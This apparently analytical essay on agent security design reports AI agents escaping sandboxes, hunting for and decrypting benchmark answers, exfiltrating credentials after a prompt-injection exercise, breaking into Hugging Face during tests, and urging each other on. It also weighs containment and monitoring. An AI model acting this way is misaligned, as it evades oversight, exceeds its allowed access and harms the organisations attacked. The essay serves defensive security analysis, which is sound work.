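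Suppose a customer asks an assistant to delete some old drafts, and the assistant misreads the request and tries to delete every document. It has read only the developer's instructions and the customer's message, so the least-trusted-input rule allows it to delete any document the customer could delete. A reviewer who treats the model as a threat actor would ask what it could destroy, and would probably want a confirmation step or a backup. Permissions alone would not be enough, because limiting the model to its user's access rights, as Brauchler does, protects other customers' documents but not this customer's.

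NCC Group's published designs rely mainly on the least-trusted-input rule. In the gatekeeper design, Brauchler describes one class of model as "trusted to execute sensitive operations and never exposed to untrusted data". The orchestration tree also starts from a "high-trust" model. He acknowledges that this model is a single point of failure, but the failure he describes is an attacker gaining control of something it reads. If the model misbehaved without an attacker, it could call the same functions, and hiding outside text from it would not help. CaMeL has a similar gap, because its interpreter runs whatever program the privileged model writes unless a policy forbids one of the steps.

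The firm also recommends controls that do not depend on where the text came from.

| Control | Depends on whose text the model has read? | Effect on a model that misbehaves on trusted text |
|---|---|---|
| Capability shifting | Yes | None, because the user's tools all stay available |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | None on the model with the account functions |
| Running calls with the user's session | No | Limits the damage to what the user could do |
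| Confirmation outside the model | No | Stops the action if the user notices the mistake |
| Fallback in ordinary code | No | Takes effect whatever the model decides |

### The factory and the oil plant

NCC Group's two safety examples are about fallbacks. In the 2024 article, a factory uses a model to shut down production when conditions threaten workers' lives. Brauchler considers what "a malfunctioning or malicious model" might do, without separating the two. It could leave the equipment running when workers are in danger, leading to deaths, or stop it repeatedly and reduce production hours. He recommends keeping the model but adding code that checks for known dangerous conditions, and a failsafe that halts production if the model misjudges them.

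The failsafe can stop the equipment when the model does not, but it cannot keep the equipment running when the model signals a stop, so a misbehaving model can still cost the factory money. Brauchler thinks overriding a stop is a much harder decision than forcing one, because someone would have to dismiss a warning about danger to life as faulty. He would instead adjust the model until it raises no more false alarms than the organisation can tolerate.

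The 2025 article that sets out the least-trusted-input rule also discusses an oil plant where models monitor the sensors and judge whether the plant is at risk. NCC Group recommends that physical sensors, conventional algorithms or people be able to override the models, so that a dangerous process can still be stopped if the models miss it. It recommends this even for models known to be highly reliable. If the sensor readings are genuine, the least-trusted-input rule gives no reason to distrust the models, but the fallback is still needed because models sometimes make mistakes.

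Both examples have advantages that most office software lacks. A gauge can measure pressure independently of the model, and stopping a machine is usually safer than letting it run. For an office agent, code can cap spending or limit how many files the agent deletes in an hour, but no comparable measurement shows whether the agent's summary of a contract is honest. Even in a factory, the code catches only the dangers that engineers anticipated.

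### Limits that work whatever the cause

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks of agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Its examples of misbehaviour come from Claude models, which have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions, including in ways nobody thought to forbid.

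Anthropic's main answer is to limit the agent's environment. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot leak it from there, whether a user, an attacker or the model itself is at fault. Anthropic designed Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to run code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's credentials stay outside, and the machine can access only the folders the user has chosen, though Claude could still damage the files in them. Anthropic chose this design partly in case Claude is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers and users do not want.

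An internal exercise at Anthropic shows that text from a trusted user can carry an attack. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. In 24 of 25 repeated runs, the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address. This was an attack, but the instructions came from the user, so the least-trusted-input rule would have let the agent do everything the employee could do. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably have stopped it.

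### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed". The tests measured how well models could exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. They got around both restrictions, shared what they found and looked for answers to their tasks on other companies' systems. At Hugging Face, they obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

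The incident happened mainly because the agents were cheating on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed, also by cheating, but believed the grading software would check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check, so the break-in could not improve their scores.

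NCC Group's least-trusted-input rule would have given little warning. The tasks came from OpenAI, and the early messages between agents came from agents working on those tasks. Under the rule, a model's output inherits the trust of its input, so those messages would have counted as trusted. Yet they changed what the agents did. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but went ahead after another told it to. Others saw what was happening and refused to take part. A reviewer who treated every agent as a threat actor would at least have asked what each one could do with the services it could reach.

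The cryptographer Matthew Green sees a wider danger in these messages. In a passage that Willison quotes from *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), Green argues that the agents had the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. Personal agents that read each other's emails and shared documents could pass on instructions in the same way. A model that misbehaves on its own can then become the attacker in another model's prompt injection, and defences against untrusted text help again at that step.

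The incident does not show how often ordinary business assistants misbehave, because OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But Green notes that Anthropic found similar incidents in its own tests, and Willison reports that agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute in late July also targeted real organisations, without success.

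Security specialists disagree about whether to blame the agents. CovertSwarm's *The OpenAI agent didn’t “go rogue”. The containment failed* blames the containment. A practitioner named Keirstead told The Stack that high-security tests normally use hardware to block outgoing data, and that proper monitoring would have raised an alarm as soon as an agent got out. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), says OpenAI judged the model's intent once, at the start, but should have reassessed the risk each time the agent gained a new capability.

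OpenAI accepts both explanations. It found faults in the model's training, and acknowledges that it was not running its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning during these tests. Its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer who treats the model as untrusted doesn't have to decide whether the agents "went rogue", because the same controls were missing either way.

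### Whether anything can hold a capable model

The incident also raises an objection to the consultancies' whole approach, which relies on ordinary code to limit the model. That code has flaws, and a capable model can search for them for hours, so the code may become less able to contain models as they improve. Trail of Bits' own tests in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) support this. A capable agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine, though not from a minimal one built for security.

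A confused deputy stops being dangerous once it loses its extra authority. A model that misbehaves without an attacker is a harder problem, because a capable agent may attack the code that took its authority away.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets requirements that apply whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned goal. The researchers also assume the model may attack the parts of the system that enforce the rules, so those parts must withstand it as an operating system withstands a hostile program. This is closer to Brauchler's 2024 rule than to the designs that followed it. However, the paper's eleven case studies all involve outside attackers, so they do not test whether the approach can contain a model that misbehaves on its own.

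The researchers reply to the objection by blaming the implementation. They say the shared package service described earlier broke three of their principles: complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege.

They conclude that the incident does not prove containment ineffective, only that developers have to apply the principles to every shared service and indirect route. They add that explicit policies have three advantages over relying on the model's behaviour. People can read the rules and see why the system allowed an action. Software can check the rules and the code that enforces them against a specification. And developers can tighten the rules without undoing earlier restrictions. If A₁ is the set of actions a policy allows and A₂ is a narrower set, then

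A₂ ⊆ A₁

and every action that the first policy blocked remains blocked under the second. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee, because a change that fixes one behaviour may bring back another.

This reply answers the claim that containment is impossible in principle, but it is less convincing against the practical objection. The guarantee about tightening holds only if the enforcement code works correctly, and a capable agent would attack that code. A clear rule against internet access does not help if the agent finds a flaw in the program that enforces it. Checking that program against a specification could help, but the researchers acknowledge that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

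The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Green criticises the company for not patching a flaw that had been public for weeks, plainly a failure of implementation. But OpenAI had also tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Those were implementation failures too, but that is not very reassuring, because any escape can be explained that way afterwards. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the incident a "normal accident", the kind to expect as technical systems become more complicated. Green reports that in late September, after announcing stronger controls, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model because it had caught another agent breaking out.

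The recommendation to keep the code that enforces restrictions small and purpose-built is the more useful part of the reply. The Trail of Bits test supports it, although the firm warns that its agent might have escaped from the minimal machine with more time. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can run, starting each task in a fresh environment, and monitoring actively. These measures reduce an agent's opportunity to find a flaw and make people more likely to notice it trying.

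Isolation and monitoring can conflict, however. Companies that considered Claude Cowork told Anthropic that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring. OpenAI now requires that its more capable models' written reasoning be monitored in all training and testing that involves tool use. It expects staff to pause the activity for the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

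A model can also do harm without escaping. An agent with permission to edit a company's accounts could falsify them using only the actions its policy allows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not try to eliminate deception by models, so someone would have to check the accounts against the bank's records, much as the oil plant checks its models against separate sensors.
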